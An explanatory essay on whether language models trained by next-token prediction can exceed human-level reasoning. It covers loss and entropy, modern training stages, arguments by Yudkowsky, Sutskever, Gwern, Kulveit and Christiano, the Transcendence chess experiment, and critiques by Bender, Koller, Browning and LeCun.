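# Can next-token predictors reason without limit? The arguments, and the record of claims that they never would

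## What next-token prediction is, and four kinds of limit

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the probabilities fit a huge collection of existing text. Such programs now write software and prove theorems, and researchers have disagreed for years about how far the method can go. Some think that learning to predict text sets no upper limit on ability, while others think a system built on prediction will never reason properly about space, physics or mathematics, however large it gets. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "next-token prediction" and have different kinds of limit in mind.

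### The objective and its score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The cat sat on the", a model outputs a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. During training, software checks which token came next in the text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to give that token a higher probability. It does this at every position in the text, over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. The goal of giving the highest possible probability to the token that comes next is called the next-token objective. A model with no other training is called a base model.

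The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, averaged over all tokens.

L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and q is the probability the model gives that token based on all the tokens before it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the true token a probability of 1/2, the loss on that token is 1 bit, and if it gave 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The average loss over those two tokens is 2 bits per token. A lower loss is better. It is zero when the true token had probability 1, and about 10 bits when it had probability 1/1,000.

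*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes this as the standard objective for training language models. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain that a coding scheme using the model's probabilities can store each token in about as many bits as the model's loss on that token. Predicting a text well is therefore the same task as compressing it well, leaving aside the space the model itself takes up.

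The trained model writes by autoregressive generation, which means it picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text as input for the next pick.

Despite its name, next-token prediction can train a model to look more than one token ahead. The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives two reasons. First, predicting the next move in a chess game may require working out the opponent's replies several moves on, so the objective rewards looking ahead wherever that helps predict the present token. Second, in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, calculations made at one position remain available at later positions, so training tunes early calculations to serve later predictions too. The essayist and colleagues trained four ordinary transformers and four with that tuning switched off, at sizes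 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the altered ones fell further behind as size grew. They called the experiments preliminary and published no figures, but the mechanism follows from how training works and doesn't depend on these results.

The training objective also does not describe what goes on inside the finished network. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. The essay cites research by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares such positions using something like a rotation. The analogy shows that a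 network trained to predict text is not necessarily limited to shallow word statistics, but it does not establish what any particular network has learned.

### Why the loss cannot reach zero

Suppose a collection of text often contains the words "she tossed the coin and it came up", followed by "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. The best predictor gives each word a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 1 bit every time. A predictor that gives "heads" a probability of 3/4 and "tails" 1/4 has a loss of 0.42 bits when heads comes up and 2 bits when tails does, which averages 1.21. No predictor can average less than 1 bit, because the preceding words don't determine which one comes next.

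That unavoidable bit is the entropy of the text at that point, and the additional 0.21 is the excess. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that expected loss equals the entropy of the language plus the excess entropy. The excess is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and no change to the model can reduce the entropy of the language.

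Ordinary prose is full of points where the next letter is uncertain. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69 percent, and the errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the sentence could continue in several ways. From a larger set of guesses, made with the preceding 100 letters known, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. His samples came from a single book, and he noted considerable sampling error.

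Present-day models give a more precise loss but still no firm floor. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) scored base models on web text from August 2026, chosen to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training. The lowest loss was 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. That is equivalent to compressing the text to about 6 percent of its original size, the measure used in *Uncheatable Eval* (2026). Fitting curves to models of different sizes, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss measured, since the floor can't be higher than a loss some model has already reached. So anywhere from none to about a fifth of the best model's loss could be avoidable.

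Even a reliable estimate of the gap would be a poor measure of ability. If one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model has 10 extra bits of loss on each of those tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.01 bits per token. It could therefore be very close to the floor and still get all the hard answers wrong.

### How developers build a system in 2026

In 2026, companies no longer train the systems they deploy on prediction alone. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the whole training sequence in unusual detail for two models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters.

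Pretraining comes first and produces a base model. Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens for the larger model and 48 trillion for the smaller, beginning with text and then adding images, video and sound. An extra component learns to predict several tokens at once, so even pretraining is not purely next-token prediction. A "mid-training" stage then uses a mixture of data that includes records of AI agents carrying out coding and research tasks. Finally, a short round of supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses.

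The reinforcement learning stage changes the goal of training. At each step, Xiaomi's model attempts 1,568 tasks 16 times each. Tests and automated graders score the attempts. The training software then raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers it for those in the worse ones. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so Xiaomi drops the task. On DeepSWE, a test of programming ability, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this stage.

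Pretraining and reinforcement learning both adjust the probability of one token after another, and the finished system still writes one token at a time. Pretraining raises the probability of tokens that some author wrote, while reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens that the model itself produced on the way to a good result. The term "next-token predictor" accurately describes the form of a 2026 system's output but misdescribes what its developers trained it to achieve.

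Chain of thought and tools also matter to the debate. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and uses as input for what follows. OpenAI states in its documentation for GPT-5.5 that it uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason this way, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates this approach to the period from 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Tools come through the harness, the software around the model, which can run programs that the model writes, search the web, or let the model try again after an error.

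The training text has also changed. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it synthetic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model, other models generated the synthetic data. Arguments about what a model could learn from human writing alone therefore only partly apply to these systems.

### Four claims about limits

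Someone who says that next-token prediction has limits may mean that the objective stops rewarding improvement at some level, that the data lack the needed information, that the network or its way of generating text cannot carry out the computation, or that the approach needs too many resources to be practical. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another.

One kind of limit comes from the training objective. Suppose a model is trained only on chess games between club players, who in a certain position find the strongest move a quarter of the time and play a weaker one otherwise. A model that reproduces those frequencies has an average loss of 0.81 bits on that move, while one that gives the strongest move a probability of 3/4 has a loss of 1.60 bits. The objective thus favours the model that copies the players' mistakes at the right rate, and once a model does so, further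 training on those games doesn't push it towards stronger play. This limits what the model outputs by default. How much chess skill a network needs to predict the players that well, and whether a different prompt would bring out more of it, are separate questions.

The same essay on myopia argues more generally that the objective gives no credit for an output's effects on the world, because the training text exists before the model makes any prediction. It concludes that this rules out no capability in theory, since a predictor could learn to predict any behaviour, but that pure imitation may be unable to compete with reinforcement learning in practice.

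A knowledge cutoff is an example of a data limit. Claude Opus 5's is May 2026, so making the model larger would not tell it who won a football match that June, though a web search would. Majumdar (2026) generalises this in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve, and proves that no model of any size or design can exceed it. He divides the remaining uncertainty into two parts. Supplying missing information removes the first, as when a programmer clarifies an ambiguous request. The second is permanent, because some tasks, such as creative writing, have no single right output. For formal proofs and fully specified programs the ceiling is 1, meaning that the problem statement determines the answer. Majumdar's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a barrier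 in mathematics, a field where sceptics have predicted one.

A model can have all the information that determines an answer and still be unable to work it out. Two large numbers determine their product, for example, but someone has to multiply them. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token, and those may not be enough if it must answer immediately. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports a theorem of this kind by the computer scientist Binghui Peng and colleagues. They studied questions that combine two facts, such as when Frédéric Chopin's father was born, and proved that a single-layer transformer cannot solve this kind of task once the range of possible questions is too large for its number of parameters. Real models have scores of layers and can use a chain of thought to spread a calculation over many tokens, so how far such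 results apply to them depends on which system and which way of answering the proof covers.

Cost is another kind of limit. In the open model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks steadily but slowly as models grow. By their fits, halving it takes between 9 and 38 times as many parameters, depending on the family, and cutting it to a tenth takes between about 1,600 and 170,000 times as many. These curves don't rule out further improvement, but a developer would eventually run out of money or electricity unless somebody found a cheaper method.

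Only some of these limits are principled ceilings, meaning levels of ability that the method could not exceed with any amount of data, size or computation. A cost limit is never a principled ceiling, and a data limit is one only if no text that anyone could collect contains the necessary information.

### Present failure and impossibility

In early 2023 Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues tested GPT-4 on multiplication. According to Quanta Magazine, it solved 59 percent of problems with two three-digit numbers and 4 percent of problems with two four-digit numbers. The team then trained the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples. It did well on new problems that resembled the examples, but it was right 2 percent of the time when asked to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination missing from its training.

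These findings are about two models under stated conditions. "No model of this kind could multiply large numbers" is a claim about every model that anyone might build in the same way, even with more data, more layers or a better training recipe. One genuine success would refute it, but proving it requires an argument from a property that all such models share, because no number of failures is enough. Peng's theorem provides such an argument for a single layer.

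Benchmarks have the same problem. Majumdar points out that the leading models get similar scores on most writing tests, well below the maximum, whereas on the mathematics tests where their scores are similar, they are near the maximum. He takes this as a sign of a permanent ceiling in writing. The pattern is consistent with that, but it would also appear if all current models had the same weakness, or if the graders disagreed with one another.

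Whether such a claim is true also depends on what "of this kind" covers. In another case that Quanta Magazine describes, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, then tested them on 100-digit numbers. A standard version got about 3 percent right, and a version with extra information about each digit's position got 98 percent. This refutes the claim that transformers cannot learn to add numbers longer than those they trained on, but not the same claim about the standard version. Reinforcement learning and tools raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A 2026 system that multiplies by writing and running a short program refutes the claim that nothing built on a language model will ever get such sums right, but it doesn't show whether a base model could do them in a single pass.

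## The case that prediction has no human-level ceiling

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. According to the argument against a human-level ceiling, training a model to predict the next token of that text does not, in principle, limit it to the abilities of the best human writers.

In April 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued against this reasoning in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He thinks the task keeps getting harder beyond the intelligence of the cleverest person who wrote any of it, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

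### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes, such as "10403, 101, 103". Whoever wrote that line only had to choose 101 and 103 and multiply them, but a predictor is given 10403 first and has to find the factors. It could divide by each prime in turn until it reached 101, the 26th, which leaves no remainder. If it can't factor the number and spreads its probability evenly over the 143 three-digit primes, it gives the right one a probability of 1/143, a loss of about 7.2 bits. Once it has the first prime, it can find the second by dividing.

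The task becomes easy if the primes come first. In "101, 103, 10403", the predictor can't know which primes the writer will pick, but once it has seen them it only needs to multiply. Suppose the writer picks two different three-digit primes at random and puts the smaller one first. There are 10,153 such pairs, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of 13.3 bits per line. This minimum is the same if the product comes first, because the line contains the same information. But to reach it, the predictor then has to factor the product instead of multiplying the primes.

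Some text gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only has to multiply, but a model predicting the text has to work out the primes from their product. Three-digit primes give only 10,153 products of two different primes, so a model could memorise every answer. There are roughly 10²⁹⁷ primes with 300 digits, which is far too many to memorise, and guessing one at random would add nearly 1,000 bits to the model's prediction loss. Any laptop can multiply two of these primes instantly, but nobody has published a practical method for factoring the product. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, obviously won't succeed with primes of any serious size. He uses the example to show that predicting text can require more intelligence than its writer had.

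His second example makes the same point with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing the string is quick, but working back from it to the text is practically impossible. An author can easily publish a hash followed by the text behind it, but predicting the text from the hash would require breaking the function. One commenter on the essay had heard skilled Google engineers say that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level. The commenter said this example changed the engineers' minds.

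The hash example also shows why the essay's title separates predictors from imitators. A program rewarded for producing realistic pages could invent a phrase, compute its hash, and print the hash before the phrase. A participant in the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that next-token training pushes a model away from doing this. Each training text contains one particular hash, and a model that predicted the hash of a phrase it had invented would nearly always be wrong. It gets a lower loss by spreading its probability evenly over the possible characters. When it generates such a page, it therefore prints a random-looking string and then an unrelated phrase.

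Hashes and large primes are extreme cases and make up very little of the internet. Scientific papers are a more realistic example. Researchers run an experiment and write down what happened, whereas someone predicting the results section from the methods section has to work out what will happen. The same goes for news stories about events that perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee.

Even human mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. Someone can write that 7 × 8 is 54 without any effort, but predicting that mistake requires knowledge of how the writer does arithmetic and which wrong answers are likely. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to play him, errors included, without being as error-prone as he is. Similarly, a model that reproduces the mistakes of the club chess players described earlier may encode more knowledge of chess than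 they have.

The training objective would also reward a model for doing very quickly what took a writer much longer. A person may spend an hour on the verses of a rap battle, but GPT-4 had to predict each next word within the steps its layers allow, a number Yudkowsky put loosely at 200.

### Text as a record of the world

Results sections and news stories are hard to predict because their authors don't choose the facts they report. Cleo Nardo generalizes this point in the essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, where "GPT-N" stands for any future GPT-style model. She argues that people are only one part of the process that produces text, and that the rest is everything they observe and report. She therefore rejects the view that, since nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, it isn't in the training text, so a model doesn't need to know it.

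Her example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. The internet contains many games that Stockfish has played against itself. A person may have typed them in, but that person's chess skill has no effect on the moves. To predict the moves well, a model would have to play at about Stockfish's level. Anyone could then use it as a chess engine by giving it the opening of a game between two Stockfish programs and playing the move it predicts. Nardo claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't prevent a language model from learning to do this. The network may still be unsuited to it.

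A reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* added that human experts specialise, so a system that only matched each expert in their own field would be far more capable than any one person.

Engine games are a special case, because a superhuman system produced them. In AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), the newsletter writer Reeves retells a medical example that doesn't need such a system, and credits it to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Doctors write down the histories of patients with a new disease that they don't understand. One patient farms bats, arrived with a cough, and later developed a fever. A predictor has to predict the word "fever" from the text before it. A weak model guesses it because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. To do better, a model needs something like a theory of the disease, even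 though the doctors who wrote the histories didn't have one.

A hypothetical example shows how the objective would reward this. Suppose 30 percent of the patients develop a fever, and they are exactly the ones who handled bats in the ten days before the cough began. A model that knows only the 30 percent rate has an average loss of 0.88 bits when predicting the fever, while a model that has found the rule has zero loss. Training would therefore favour a medical discovery that no doctor had made. This example is more persuasive than the hash because finding the rule doesn't require an impossible computation. The histories must mention the bats and the dates, however, and a common objection to language models is that text leaves out this kind of information.

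Ilya Sutskever applied similar reasoning to people in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023), twelve days before Yudkowsky's essay. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, which for text by people includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that a model that understood how such traits produce behaviour could combine them in new ways. It could then make a good guess at what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person had ever lived.

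Patel asked where the insight would come from, and Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people. His answer has a gap that Nardo's argument doesn't, because training corrects bad predictions of Stockfish's games, which are in the training text, but can't correct bad guesses about what the imaginary sage would write, since no such text exists. The model might extrapolate real wisdom, or it might produce what novelists write when they need a wise character. Sutskever himself expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

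### The last bits of the loss

These examples show that some text rewards abilities beyond human level. They don't show that training would put much weight on it. The essayist Gwern addressed this in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he argues that a model learns the easy patterns first, so the small improvements that remain late in training are the ones that need reasoning. He gives rough losses for each stage:

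| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near one another |
| About 2 | Enough grammar and context for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
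| About 0.7 | As much as a person predicting the same kind of text |

Early in training, a model's predictions improve a lot with little understanding, while later improvements are small but require much more. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses evenly between "he" and "she" loses one bit at the pronoun, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. A reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but it hardly changes the average. Gwern estimates that a story that calls someone alive and then treats him as dead ten sentences later adds even less, under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He infers that the remaining gap between a model and the human figure must consist largely of errors like these, in cause and effect, common sense, other people's motives, and keeping an argument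 on course.

Gwern himself found the argument too neat at first, and he compares it to a magic trick. Perfect prediction would require understanding, but real training might never get close to perfect prediction. Learning subtle patterns might require more text than exists, a network too large to build, or a different design. A model might also keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that the approach worked in practice. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody had predicted quantitatively where its new abilities would appear, and nobody could say what a further drop in loss would bring.

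The worry about facts still holds, and later measurements support it. In English a character is usually one byte, so the 0.48 bits per byte that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured for the best base model is below the 0.7 bits per character that Gwern took as human level. The two numbers come from different kinds of text, so they don't prove that the model would predict the same pages better than a person. But they fit the earlier point that average loss is a poor measure of ability. A model can gain on names, dates and stock phrases, which people predict poorly, and still do worse than people where the text calls for thought. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay went further, claiming that GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, was already better than people at predicting nearly all text except the small part that people care about, such as the answers to maths tests. Gwern's argument gives a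 good reason to expect reasoning to lower the loss, but it doesn't show that every reduction in the loss comes from reasoning.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Chess allows a more direct test because ratings measure skill. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal, asked what would happen if an advanced GPT learned only from games between humans, with all computer games removed. In titotal's view, it would mainly model how a champion such as Magnus Carlsen thinks, and would still lose badly to Stockfish, which is built to win. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play above human level when prompted with "This is a game which white wins". As in the prime-number example, the predictor would be given the result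 first and would have to work out what led to it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran an experiment close to the one titotal described, but with weak players in place of champions. Using about a billion games from the chess site Lichess, they trained several small transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the game records one character at a time. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data gave only the moves and the result of each game, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

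At the right setting, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues give about 1450 for the first model elsewhere in the paper. That model therefore played about 450 to 500 points above the best player in its training data. The third model did not rise above 1500.

The setting that mattered was the temperature, which controls how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability the model gives it. At lower temperatures, it raises each probability to a higher power and then rescales them to add up to 1, which favours the most likely move. Near zero, the program plays that move every time.

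In the earlier position, where club players find the strongest move 25 percent of the time, suppose their other choices are spread evenly over five weaker moves, at 15 percent each. A model that copies these players perfectly finds the strongest move 25 percent of the time at temperature 1, but 97 percent of the time at temperature 0.1, because that move is still the players' most common choice. A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players, so it cancels mistakes that differ from one player to the next but not mistakes they share. If the other 75 percent of players all chose the same tempting move, the model would choose it almost every time at a low temperature.

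Zhang and colleagues also prove that in their simplified setting the models need the lower temperature. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data and all face the same range of positions. Write R(fᵢ) for the average quality of player i's moves, and f for a model that copies the mixture perfectly. Then

R(f) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

The copy's quality of play is the average of the players' quality, so it can't exceed that of the best player. This result assumes that all players count equally in every position. According to the paper, a model that gave some players more weight than others might surpass them all without the change in temperature.

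The measurements fit this explanation. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model seems to have improved mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

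The third model's failure is consistent with this too. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found the least variety in the data that included ratings up to 1500. They hypothesize that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. On this account, stronger players' mistakes have more in common, so voting removes fewer of them. The measurement covers openings and endgames better than the middle of the game, where most positions occur only once.

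The experiment refutes the general claim that a model can't outperform every person whose behaviour it learned to predict, but the best rating was only about 1500, slightly below Stockfish's weakest setting. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. Their game records also put the result after the moves, so the experiment didn't test Shlomi's idea.

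### Kulveit's objection

Toward the end of his essay, Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected the next day. He agreed that learning to predict the internet needn't stop at human-level intelligence, but thought the comparison with humans was confused.

Kulveit argued that predicting what the senses will report, which is part of what a human brain does, has no upper limit either. A friend of his had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson. To do that work, a brain has to predict the combined effects of a vast number of particle collisions, as they appear after detectors and computers have processed them. Predicting all sensory input perfectly would require understanding everything in the universe that can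 be understood, and so would predicting all text perfectly. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly describes people as predictors of the next piece of sense data.

In the exchange under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit called it a type error to compare the difficulty of predicting text with that of being a human. Predicting text is a task that someone can do well or badly, while being an actual human suggests doing a task to a certain standard. He argued that if both are held to a realistic standard, neither is harder, because people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 would fail at what people do. He added that his phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and he can't, but that this doesn't make the phone more intelligent.

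Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was replying to people who think that a system trained on human text has no use for abilities that humans lack. Another commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that the task is harder than matching human performance at it, as is also true of playing chess or calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this.

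Read that way, the claim is correct but much less dramatic. If nearly every task leaves room above human performance, that room isn't special to text prediction, and its existence doesn't show how good a particular predictor will become. The claim does answer the argument Yudkowsky set out to refute, that the objective stops rewarding improvement at human level. He only needs to show that a model at that level could lower its loss by becoming more capable. The engine games and the case histories show this without any comparison between GPT's task and a human life. Kulveit and Yudkowsky agree on this point.

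### From reward to ability

Kulveit's second objection is that real models have limited resources, and a loss function can reward something that no system will ever achieve. Some people try to predict lottery numbers because a correct prediction would make them rich, but we learn very little about their abilities from that. A network has a fixed amount of computation, so it will lower its loss wherever doing so takes the least computation. Kulveit argues that random human errors are like lottery numbers, so trying to predict them is mostly a waste. The easiest way to predict systematic errors is often to copy the process that produced them, which makes the model think more like the person it predicts.

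Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related point in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He described a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians over 350 years. Yet a player who picks at random still wins a third of the games, and the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by that player. Similarly, knowing how hard it is to predict the internet perfectly tells us little about a model that is far from perfect.

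The next-token objective therefore gives no reason to expect progress to stop at human level, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that level. Whether it does depends on the limits of data, computation and cost described earlier.

Christiano also asked how much a model's most useful thinking depends on copying the people it predicts. Someone could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. Christiano expected the second method to be the most useful one for most economically important work, although a model also has unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. He thought a model that predicted perfectly would have almost no use for the human steps. But he expected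 AI to transform the world well before models reached that point, so researchers have to test how much a given model relies on those steps.

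## The case that text cannot teach how the world works

Some researchers think text leaves out so much of what people know that no amount of it could teach a system how the world works. For example, a model couldn't learn from case histories that only patients who handled bats develop a fever unless the doctors wrote down who had handled bats. These researchers give different reasons for their view, and a good reply to one often doesn't address the others.

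### Form, meaning and the octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a text file. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, usually what the speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means working out that intent. Someone who asks "Could you open the window?" wants a particular window opened. A language model's training text contains the sentence but not the window or the speaker's intent, so in their view the model has nothing to connect the sentence to.

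They illustrate this with a story. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and gets very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus sends the sort of praise B used to send, and she suspects nothing. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with only a few sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a defence.

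Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, replies that scientists are often in the octopus's position. Early astronomers saw points of light moving across the sky without knowing what moved them. They tried many wrong theories and eventually found a better one, partly by preferring simple explanations to complicated ones. Guerzhoy thinks the octopus could do the same with the messages. If the islanders' conversation changed with the tides, for example, the octopus could guess which words were about tides. He then asks whether, without this clue, the octopus could use constants such as π, which would turn up in the islanders' talk of physics and mathematics.

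Form alone can carry a lot of structure. Suppose a text mentions that, in a straight line, the town of Arden is 3 kilometres from Brill, Brill is 4 kilometres from Corby, and Arden is 5 kilometres from Corby. A reader who has never been there can work out that the directions from Brill to the other two towns form a right angle, though no sentence mentions one. With enough distances, the reader could draw a map of the whole country. But the distances alone would not show which way up the map goes, or whether it is a mirror image of the real country. More text could add that Arden is north of Brill, but the reader would then need a way to find out which direction "north" is.

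Bender and Koller's argument is strongest on that last step. If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, relations among words can't supply all of it. But much of the practical knowledge in the story doesn't depend on that step. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot still doesn't know what a bear is, but the disagreement would no longer be about what the system can do. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes of this kind to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Bender and Koller did make some testable claims about ability, including one that form alone could not teach arithmetic.

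### Language as a narrow channel

In August 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in *AI and the limits of language* that language holds only a small part of human knowledge. Their argument doesn't depend on a definition of meaning. They argue that every way of representing something keeps some information and drops the rest. Language works well for naming objects, properties and relations, but poorly for describing irregular shapes, the motion of objects or the movements needed to surf a wave. Pictures can show irregular shapes, but nobody can draw "Either Picasso or Twombly". Reading a musical score, hearing the piece and being able to play it are also different ways of knowing the music.

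Browning and LeCun argue that people manage with a medium as poor as language because they already share an understanding of the world. "The box was in the pen" makes sense to someone who knows the sizes of boxes, playpens and ink pens. They grant that language models pick up some of this background from surrounding text, and that predicting the answers to puzzles gives a model "some genuine understanding", because only a few of the endless possible answers to a puzzle are right. But they call this understanding shallow, like that of a student who has learned the jargon of a subject, and conclude that a system that learns only from language would always fall far short of people, however long it trained.

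Some of their evidence was about the systems of 2022, not language itself. They wrote that a model could remember only about a paragraph, and could explain long division without being able to do it. Neither problem follows from learning through text, since books explain long division well.

Browning and LeCun also conclude too much from the image of a narrow channel. A slow telegraph line can transmit an entire encyclopedia if it runs for long enough, so low bandwidth limits how quickly information arrives, not what kind. Trillions of tokens compensate for much of that limit, but they can't supply information that nobody has written down and nobody could infer from what people have written. A surfer's exact muscle movements may fall into that category, but physicists have written equations that describe how waves break. Browning and LeCun therefore make a good case that text is a bad way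 to acquire physical skills, and a weaker one that it can't convey facts about how the physical world behaves.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun has tried to quantify what text leaves out by estimating how much visual data a young child receives. He starts from developmental psychologists' estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the two nerves together send the brain about two megabytes a second, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes over four years.

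LeCun's figures have changed. In March 2024, he put the optic nerve's rate at about 20 megabytes a second (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), assuming ten bytes a second for each fibre (Le, 2025, *Model Distillation*). He gave the lower rate in a 2026 interview that Gamble describes in *AI for the Real World*.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second for each fibre | 10 | 1 |
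| What a child has seen by age four | 10¹⁵ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Text used to train a large model | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Time a person would need to read it | 170,000 years | 400,000 years |

In the first version of the comparison, the child had seen 50 times as much data as the model had read, but in the second the amounts are about equal. The second version can still show that a child gets a lot of data without reading, but it no longer shows that text is scarce.

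The larger problem is that the amount of knowledge in a byte of data varies. A child who stared at a blank wall for four years would receive as many bytes by this count as one who played outdoors. A participant in the forum discussion *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* made the same point about looking at a familiar bedroom wall. LeCun replies, as Le also records, that video is more redundant than text, but that self-supervised learning needs redundancy because it works by predicting parts of the data from other parts. He is right that a system can't learn to predict a stream with no regularities. But once it has learned a regularity, further examples of it add bytes and very little knowledge.

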